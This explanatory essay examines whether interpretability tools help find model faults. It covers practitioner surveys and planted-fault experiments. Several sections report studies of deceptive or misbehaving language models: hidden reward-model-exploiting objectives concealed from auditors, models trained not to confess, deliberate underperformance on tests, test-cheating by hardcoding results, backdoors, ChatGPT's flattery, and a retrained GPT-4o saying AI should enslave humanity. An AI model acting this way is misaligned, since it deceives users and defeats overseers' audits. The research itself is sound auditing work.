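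The argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel or letter means little on its own, so a model that works with images or text must first construct useful features. Rudin recognized this difference and cited neural networks that classify a photograph by comparing its parts with parts of training photographs, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel, so researchers have to measure experimentally how much performance a language model loses by being made interpretable.

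In 2022, Anthropic tried one of the mildest possible changes. It replaced the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation with SoLU, which multiplies each input by its softmax weight within the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This makes neurons suppress one another. Inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02, while four inputs of 1 all shrink to 0.25. A network that spreads a concept thinly over many neurons loses most of the signal, so training favors putting it in a few. The share of neurons with a quickly recognizable meaning rose from 35% to 60%, and performance stayed the same. However, the change may have made some of the remaining features even harder to find, which a count of readable neurons would not show.

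In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made a much more drastic change, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. Only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron had few connections, so researchers could trace them by hand.

In one task, the model had to close a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. In an early layer, one neuron detected any quotation mark and another distinguished the two kinds. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end. The model could still do the task after the researchers removed the rest of the network. Across their tasks, such circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

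Gao and colleagues estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of the same ability. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and readability, so scale helped once the researchers had made readability a goal. But they couldn't yet keep models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier developers compete on what they can get from a given amount of computing power, so none would use this much more of it to make a commercial model readable.

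Guide Labs, a startup, looked for a compromise that gave up less performance. Its Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and a layer that represents the model's calculations as a sum of concepts, many of which people named in advance. Because the contributions add up, a user can see how much each concept raised the score of the next word, and can turn a concept down to change what the model writes. The company said the model had about 90% of the ability of comparable ordinary models, with less training data.

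That sacrifices far less performance than weight sparsity, but it also explains less, because a user can learn that a concept affected a word without learning how the earlier layers computed that the concept applied. Ordinary models may also be getting easier to read. If Cammarata is right about neurons, a developer could get some of what Guide Labs offers by studying an existing model, without giving up any performance.

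## What practitioners say and what papers cite

Asking developers is one way to find out whether they study their models without a customer or regulator requesting it. In 2015, Lipton had the impression that most of the demand for interpretability came from outside the field. Interviews published from 2019 onwards give a different picture of who uses explanations.

### Engineers as the main users

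*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organizations. About 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams didn't use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to debug models that performed poorly. They wanted to know why a model failed on certain inputs and which features they could drop.

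The other 30 or so described how their organizations used explanations. The most common users were the engineers who trained the models, and they mostly used explanations to check a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses in detail. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

The most popular explanations scored each input by its importance, usually with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly. Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance that a person has a high income when given no information about them, 30% when given only their age, 40% when given only their education and 60% when given both. Age adds 10 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Education adds 20 or 30, so its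 value is 25. Together they account for the full rise of 40 points. At the invented hospital A, SHAP, a popular program that computes these scores, would have attributed nearly all of each pneumonia diagnosis to the mark in the corner of the film.

Customers seldom saw these explanations, partly because some took too long to compute and others might have revealed private data. Explanations also often disagreed with experts' judgment, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Engineers looking for faults want to know about such disagreements, which would only confuse customers.

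These interviews are only partial evidence against Lipton's impression. Regulation requires banks' models to pass an internal audit, so some of the engineers' checking met an outside demand. Most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice, and were probably more interested in the subject than most companies. The researchers asked mainly about explanations of single predictions, and no interviewee reported deploying a method that explains a whole model.

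### Interpretability before there is a model

The engineers in those interviews mostly checked models they had already trained. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found that interpretability work often starts earlier. They interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine learning engineers, for an average of 52 minutes each.

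Before training a model, some data scientists reviewed the possible inputs with experts and chose ones that made sense. One described this as a step towards interpretable models "even though we don't have any model yet". At banks, data scientists and auditors wrote down what each input meant and why using it wouldn't break the law.

While building a model, the practitioners compared successive versions, tested cases where they knew what it should do, and looked at which inputs drove its predictions. Many had experimented with SHAP or LIME to explain individual puzzling predictions, but they were generally uneasy about both. One said that LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on random variations of a case, gave very different results each time.

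Many practitioners said that problems came up after release, when a model made an unacceptable error or the world had changed since training. They then had to find the cause, which wasn't always in the model. In one case, a data scientist told an engineer to reuse the previous settings, and the engineer couldn't tell whether the resulting trouble came from the model or from the software around it.

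In these companies, some of the understanding came before the models performed well, and some came from their faults. For one data scientist, understanding was the whole purpose of a model that predicted which users would return to a social media service. Accuracy mattered less than learning what brought them back.

The early stage depends on inputs that mean something, such as a customer's income or a patient's age. The builders of an image classifier can't choose pixels for their meaning, so they have much less to understand before training. Hong and colleagues also found their interviewees through acquaintances, and invited people who had experience with interpretability or had to explain their models to others. We can learn from the interviews how such work is done, but not how many practitioners do it.

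### What data scientists saw in the plots

People can use a tool regularly and still misread it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 people at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so users can plot and read each one.

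The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. On average, each person noticed 2.5 of them, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing.

| Problem | People who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data were too old to apply today | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| The average age stood in for missing ages | 4 of 11 |
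| Two inputs held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

Anyone could see without looking at a plot that data from 1994 were old. Noticing the last four problems in the table depended much more on reading the plots, and people noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

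For example, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump in the plot but took it as a fact about income rather than a fault in the data. The participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that the jump made sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Depending on the plot, only 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately describe what its main score meant, and about half didn't understand it at all. The researchers showed about half of the participants plots with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for release as the others did. Participants with more experience read the plots more accurately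 and were more reluctant to release the model.

Engineers who tell an interviewer that explanations help them debug may therefore be sincere but mistaken. Most of the 11 people in the study didn't know the dataset, though, and engineers may do better with their own data. Everyone also had one of the two tools, so the study didn't measure how many problems people would have noticed without one.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

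The newest survey of people who use explanations, in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), had 34 respondents, of whom 24 worked in academia and 6 in industry. Eighteen had used explanations to debug or improve a model. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, and 20 wanted to increase trust. Only three mentioned regulations, whereas many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees gave compliance as a main reason. The difference probably reflects who answered, since few academics need a bank's auditors to approve their models.

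About three quarters said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. But 15 of the 34 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and they cite Kaur and colleagues' finding that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

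They also had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. In a check of 25 answers, 88% matched the researchers' judgments.

| Type of explanation | Papers mainly about it | Survey respondents who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for inputs, such as SHAP | 18% | 71% |
| Concepts, including sparse autoencoders | 31% | 29% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |

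The 12% is only four people, but the gap for input scores is large. Most respondents relied on a type of explanation that is no longer the main subject of research.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that practitioners at companies have used responsible AI toolkits more since 2023, including toolkits for interpretability. They increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show the inputs and outputs that matter most to the people they answer to, which sounds more like communication than debugging.

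Many developers of products based on language models don't train a model. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people who wrote prompts for existing models and built the models into products. The researchers chose such people deliberately, so the sample doesn't show how common they are. When such a product misbehaves, its developers can rewrite the prompt or change the software around the model, but if they rent the model from another company, they usually can't see its activations.

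Developers who maintain the software for training and running large models do a lot of debugging, but much of it has little to do with what a model has learned. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) covers 308 bugs in three of these packages. Most appeared as crashes, incorrect functions or failed builds, and developers could fix 48% of them with minimal changes to the code.

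Among the people in these studies, interpretability still mostly means scoring how much each input affects the output, and few examine a network's internal computation. None of the studies focuses on the teams that train the largest models. Those teams may work quite differently, since their own reports describe engineers tracing exploding activations to particular expert modules and attention heads.

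### Influence in the citation record

Published papers also provide evidence on whether understanding affects what people build. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) collected every paper from two leading language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They used a classifier to estimate which ones were about interpretability and analysis.

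Other researchers often cited interpretability and analysis papers. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper, and most citations to the field came from outside it. But authors often cite a paper just for background, so Mosbach and colleagues looked more closely at 456 papers that a scholarly search engine had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited analysis papers. More than 33% of those from outside the field proposed new methods. Many new methods for teaching a model a task through examples in its prompt, for example, cited a study of how such examples work.

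This is good evidence that analysis sometimes affects what people build. It is harder to say whether 33% is a lot, because Mosbach and colleagues chose papers that the search engine had already marked as highly influenced, and because language-processing researchers propose new methods all the time. Analysis also had less influence on the most prominent work. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field, which were mostly popular models, datasets and methods, 28 were not highly influenced by any analysis paper.

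Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability or analysis. Most thought that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but not impossible. People who worked in the field rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, though one might expect self-interest to make them rate it higher. The researchers suggest that insiders may be judging the average paper, while outsiders see mainly the famous ones.

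Respondents valued interpretability work most for studying bias, where 72% called it very important, and reasoning, where 63% did. Engineering large language models is the subfield closest to the debugging view's claim about builders. The most common answer there was "somewhat important", and 31% said interpretability work wasn't important. Some who found interpretability useless for their own work believed that good models needed only scale and performance, much as Sutton's Bitter Lesson suggests.

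However, few of these people built commercial systems. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher. The citation study started with papers from language-processing conferences, so it may have missed influential work that appeared at machine learning conferences or on companies' websites, where much mechanistic interpretability work is published.

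Its definition of interpretability and analysis was also broad, covering any paper that aimed to understand more deeply how language systems behave or work inside. One example of influence was a group of papers on reducing bias that cited datasets for measuring stereotypes. Such a dataset can show that a model has a fault without explaining the cause. This would count as a success for interpretability on Potts's wide definition but not on a strict one.

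### Complaints that the research is of little use

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Toward Transparent AI*, two years before Mosbach and colleagues. They reviewed more than 300 works, focusing on methods for studying the inside of neural networks, and called the state of interpretability research "largely unproductive". Researchers often tested their methods on small networks with simple tasks, showed only their best results and treated a plausible guess about a neuron as a conclusion.

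One complaint from Räuker and colleagues is that many methods can only show how a network behaves on a particular dataset, so they can't reveal faults that the dataset doesn't expose. When debugging, engineers need the most help with faults that nobody has thought to look for. Räuker and colleagues recommended planting flaws in networks and scoring each method by whether it helps people find them. They hoped this test would do for interpretability what ImageNet had done for image classification.

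If engineers' need to find faults had driven this research from the start, tests of that kind would probably have been standard long before 2022. They weren't, which is evidence that much of the research had other motives. The review doesn't contradict Bhatt and colleagues' findings, though, because it left out the input scores that most engineers were using.

The review also includes some evidence that understanding can be a by-product of other engineering goals. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which contain small changes designed to fool them, tend to be easier to interpret. One study of making networks smaller found that the remaining neurons became more interpretable with almost no change in performance, but another found that removing connections did not make neurons more interpretable. The first study's result resembles Cammarata's finding that better training made InceptionV1's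 last layer more readable.

Complaints about usefulness have continued. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes "mounting concern" that much of the work hasn't had a practical impact, and calls for judging it by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, who co-wrote the paper, had found in 2024 that interpretability work had considerable influence on other papers. The two positions are compatible, since a finding can inspire many papers without changing any system that people use.

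Moshkovitz and colleagues thought it unlikely that explanation methods would follow the pattern LeCun describes, in which inventions come first and theory later. Deep learning could advance ahead of theory because researchers could use benchmark scores to see which inventions worked. Explanation methods have no comparable score, so a poor method can remain popular. In their survey, 53% of respondents had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% cited rigorous research. Of the 617 papers they analyzed, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a study with users.

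### Where the tools came from

The fact that engineers use a tool for debugging doesn't show that it came from debugging. SHAP relies on an idea from game theory that is more than 60 years older than the program. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME is titled *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, which suggests a concern with people who have to rely on a prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to decades of research on sparse coding, which some scientists used in the 1990s to study how the brain represents images. MYCIN's "why" command, however, did begin as a debugging aid.

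Barez and colleagues' history also includes people who looked inside networks long before networks were commercially useful. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that neurons in a small network had learned features people could interpret. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Neither a fault nor a successful product seems to have prompted this work. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, many respondents similarly valued interpretability as science in its own right, and one said its being "cool" was reason enough.

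If most tools originated outside debugging, the interviews support only part of the debugging view. Faults give engineers a reason to want understanding and to borrow existing methods, but someone else may have developed those methods for another purpose. Showing that a tool came from debugging would require a record of a fault that led someone to invent it.

Citations are similarly weak evidence of what led to a design. A designer may arrive at an architecture by trial and error and then cite an analysis paper that makes the choice look sensible. The search engine's software may mark that citation as highly influential because the designer's paper discusses the analysis at length.

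Citations can also miss real influence. If Rahimi was right that the best builders know things they never write down, they will use some of what they learn from faults in their next model without putting it in any paper. An engineer who once traced a loss spike to a single attention head may check the heads in every later run and have no reason to mention it in the reports on those runs.

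## Experiments on whether interpretability tools help people find faults

To test whether interpretability tools help engineers find faults they would otherwise miss, researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how many people or AI agents find it with and without the tools, much as Räuker and colleagues recommended. Because the researchers planted the fault, they know the right answer. We can't learn whether the tools help in this way from interviews or citation counts.

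### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran the best-known early experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

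Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, but the classifier had mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each photograph that had counted most towards the answer. Afterwards, only 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

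The experiment had no control group, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they were looking at the same photographs a second time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later husky and wolf experiment whose control group saw maps unrelated to the model, in case any explanation at all makes people try harder. Every real explanation method did better than these maps, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from extra effort alone.

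People could also find this fault without LIME. Twelve students had suspected snow after seeing ten answers, and the researchers had confirmed the rule by testing the classifier on more photographs.

Another of their experiments is better evidence for the debugging view, because the fault occurred naturally and people used the explanations to repair it. A widely used collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism contains headers and authors' names that reveal which group a post came from. Many researchers had published classifiers for this task without realizing that the classifiers wouldn't work on other data. Ribeiro and his coauthors compared an ordinary classifier with one trained after they had removed many of these clues.

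| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, who weren't machine learning experts, were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations. A simpler explanation method also worked, though less well than LIME.

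Other recruits looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that it shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice with new people. After just under 11 minutes of human work, the classifier was more accurate on the websites, which the recruits had never seen. This fits the debugging view, although it helped that anyone can judge whether an author's name should count as evidence of atheism.

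### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check on heat maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer, and looked at whether the maps changed. Some methods produced almost the same maps, so an engineer using one of them couldn't have told from the map that the last layers had lost everything they had learned.

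Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, then tested 15 explanation methods on four planted faults.

| Planted fault | How the researchers made it | What the heat maps revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | They put every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | They switched the labels on 10% of the training photographs | A photograph's map looked similar whether its label was right or wrong |
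| Damaged weights | They replaced weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer | Several methods' maps barely changed |
| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave networks pictures of clothes after training them on something else | Some maps looked similar to those of a network trained on clothes |

The network had clearly learned the wrong cue. When the researchers removed the animals, it still sorted 97% of the pictures of sky and bamboo as if they showed birds and dogs. The wrong labels were much harder to see, because the maps for correctly and wrongly labeled versions of the same photograph scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

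Looking at the maps could be misleading for unfamiliar inputs. With one common method, the map from a network trained on handwritten digits scored 0.7 for similarity to the map from a network trained on clothes, but the two networks' rankings of which pixels mattered were almost unrelated (correlation about 0.001).

Zeiler and Fergus's method, which they had used to find faults in AlexNet's design, was one of those that failed the damaged weights test. This doesn't refute their diagnosis, since those faults were in the first two layers and the method was insensitive to the later ones. But a tool can be good at finding one fault and useless for finding another in the same network.

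Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or damaged weights, mostly because they could see the answers were wrong. They rarely gave the heat maps as their reason.

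The testers were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. With two kinds of heat map, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With a third kind, the median was 3 for both. Most testers noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. The explanations seem to have helped somewhat here, in the case where people most needed them. Adebayo and colleagues cautioned that the testers may have relied on the models' answers because dog breeds are familiar, and that people might behave differently when they can't judge the answers themselves.

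In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations expose a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. The explanations mostly failed, especially when the cue was something like a slight blur in the background. A heat map can show which region matters, but not what about it matters. At the invented hospital A, a map would have drawn attention to the mark in the corner of the film. If the network had relied on the grain of the portable machine's images instead, the map might have highlighted the lungs and wrongly reassured everyone.

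### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a much more complicated fault in a language model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Developers often train such models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Marks and colleagues gave Haiku the hidden objective of exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 things reward models supposedly overrate, such as chocolate in recipes. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these and to conceal why.

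*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could study the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. This fits the debugging view, but four teams is a small sample. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result also doesn't show how much studying the internals helped.

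Later experiments suggest that the data contributed a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data that left them out. If an autoencoder has to be trained on the documents that reveal the fault, it may be little more than a complicated way of searching them.

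Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to get around this with two copies of the model they were investigating. One copy turns a vector of activations h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the two vectors:

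‖h − ĥ‖²

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, but a text that captures what the activations represent should make them easier to reconstruct. The texts still contain errors. For example, the text for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions.

AI agents with this tool could identify Haiku's hidden objective without access to Haiku's training data. The tool's own training text didn't include the invented documents either. In a typical success, an agent got Haiku to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the tool's texts for Haiku's activations, which described the behavior as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help the agents.

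This is the clearest experimental success for an internal tool among these studies. However, agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training found the fictional study almost immediately, and the tool added nothing. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. It mainly helped them connect those behaviors to a common cause.

The researchers also applied the tool to a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. When they used a later layer, the texts mentioned particular biases but not the reward model. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance would have to try several layers.

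### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Because a tool may happen to suit one model, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each version, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, by training it on either documents that described the behavior or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

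The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
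| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Making the target continue plain text, with help from a second model | 58.0% |
| Making the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's answer begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. The second model wrote many different prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without that help, the agent often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the target continue plain text, it never did.

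Steering uses the model's internals by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false reports.

Other internal tools did better, but only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

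One planted behavior was skepticism about proposed AI regulations. In one version of the model with this behavior, the agent discovered it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that used only prompts, so it didn't need to see inside the model to find the behavior.

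Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped reveal this. But when the agent made the model write users' messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent a hypothesis to test.

Sometimes an internal tool produced a good clue but the agent missed it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Kaur and colleagues had seen something similar in people, who looked at plots that showed faults without recognizing them.

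In this experiment, questioning the model with well-chosen prompts worked better than looking inside it, which counts against comparing interpretability to a debugger. The investigator was a small model, though, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more work on the tools could improve the results. They didn't test the method of turning activations into text that later worked on Marks and colleagues' model.

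### When questioning is enough

Simple behavioral tests work best when a fault shows up in ordinary answers. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent reliably detected flattery and self-promotion just by chatting with the model. The testers in the 2020 study needed only the answers to reject a model that got dog breeds wrong. An engineer with such a fault has little reason to look inside the model, unless the cause also matters.

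Questioning is less reliable when a model behaves differently under investigation. Jordan Taylor and colleagues studied models trained to underperform deliberately on tests, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that outputs alone weren't enough to identify such models. Lindsey also worries that outputs will reveal fewer problems in more capable models. If so, an experiment on an older model like Llama 3.3 may make questioning look more reliable than it will be for future systems.

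Even when investigators look inside a model, a simple method may be enough. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognize harmful requests, and compared them with linear probes. A linear probe computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights. The probes did better, particularly on kinds of requests they hadn't seen in training. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team later advised researchers to start with the simplest methods and design new ones only if those fail.

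In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern with neurons. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

This comparison slightly favors the probe, because a probe needs labeled examples of a fault, and somebody has to know what the fault looks like to label them. A probe can monitor a model for a known fault with very little computation, but it is a poor way to discover one nobody has thought of. Shone and Dunlap's neurons, which need no labels, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors by comparing each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original. A developer normally has the original model, but an outside auditor might not.

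An experiment on backdoors shows how much it helps to know the fault already. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering their activations. They took one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to catch other models with backdoors, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. Adebayo and colleagues had run into much the same problem with images in their 2022 study of unsuspected cues.

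### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief additional training on one behavior changes only a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. Other researchers have worked out the subject of such training by comparing the model's activations before and after it. A fault that develops gradually over months of ordinary training may not leave such an obvious trace.

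Training a model on documents that describe its fault makes the fault even easier to find. When the agent could have these models continue plain text, with help from a second model, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs. But natural faults rarely come with thousands of documents describing them, so the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing are probably a better guide to well-hidden natural faults. The average success rate on those models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

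The investigators also knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a sound model. A developer who checks every new release needs to know that rate, because false alarms waste time and may lead people to ignore the tool. The 2020 study did include a sound model, which its human testers generally rated well.

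In one respect, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide what they were doing, and most natural faults arise without such training. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery, for example, because it was visible in the replies they received.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a naturally occurring fault, and their work shows how an internal tool can help after someone has noticed the symptom. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the five conversations the researchers examined, the texts the tool produced from the model's activations mentioned the other language well before the model wrote any of it. These texts suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers then looked at the training data and found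 prompts that had been translated into English alongside answers still in the original language.

Anyone could see this fault without the tool, but the tool helped find its cause. Searching the training data for mismatched languages might also have found the cause, so the case doesn't prove that the tool was necessary.

Shone and Dunlap studied public models whose makers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped to show how. Nobody had planted this fault, and someone looking only at test scores could easily have missed it, because the models' scores on a test of this knowledge had fallen as if the removal had worked.

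Some natural faults have no known answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They couldn't observe what the model believed, so they changed things that ought to affect its suspicions. For example, when they rewrote test prompts to sound more realistic, the texts for its activations generally mentioned testing less often.

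On 10 of 16 tests, these texts indicated suspicion in more than 5% of the model's responses. On 7 of those 10, the model's own writing never mentioned it. The tool also flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations from real use within the company, and both were about designing tests. These results are reasonable evidence that the tool detects something related to suspicion, but they don't show how often the model is actually suspicious. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the tool found suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

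## Investigations of unwanted behaviour in deployed models, 2025–2026

Developers who find a fault in a released model can't check their diagnosis against a known cause, as they could if the fault had been planted as a test, and they are often in a hurry. They can usually patch the symptom before they understand its cause, so whether debugging leads to understanding depends on what they do after the patch.

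### Flattery in ChatGPT

ChatGPT began flattering users after OpenAI updated its underlying model, GPT-4o, on April 25, 2025. Users noticed within days. OpenAI first rewrote the model's standing instructions, then on April 28 began restoring the previous version of the model. It published its fullest explanation on May 2, after it had withdrawn the flattering version.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each seemed helpful by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that this reward had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off. But no test measured flattery, and the automated tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good, so OpenAI released the model.

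As far as is publicly known, OpenAI reached this diagnosis without looking inside the network. It identified a suspect reward, but not what the network had learned from it. It had little need to know, because it could go back to the old version. Still, it kept looking for the cause after the visible problem was gone, as Shah had expected developers to do, and it promised to test for flattery before later releases.

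### A persona learned from bad code

OpenAI examined the internals of GPT-4o in June 2025 because outside researchers had discovered a fault. In February, Jan Betley and colleagues had trained the model to write code with security holes. The retrained model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a selected set. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The fault came from a laboratory experiment rather than a customer's complaint, but OpenAI lets customers retrain its models on their own data, so it had a practical reason to find out how training on insecure code could change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

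OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations. They compared the features before and after the model was trained to write bad code, picked out those that had become much more active, and tested each one by adding it to the activations or subtracting it. The feature with a particularly strong effect was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained model greatly reduced them. Apparently the network could already write in the voice of a bad character, and learning to write bad code had strengthened that ability.

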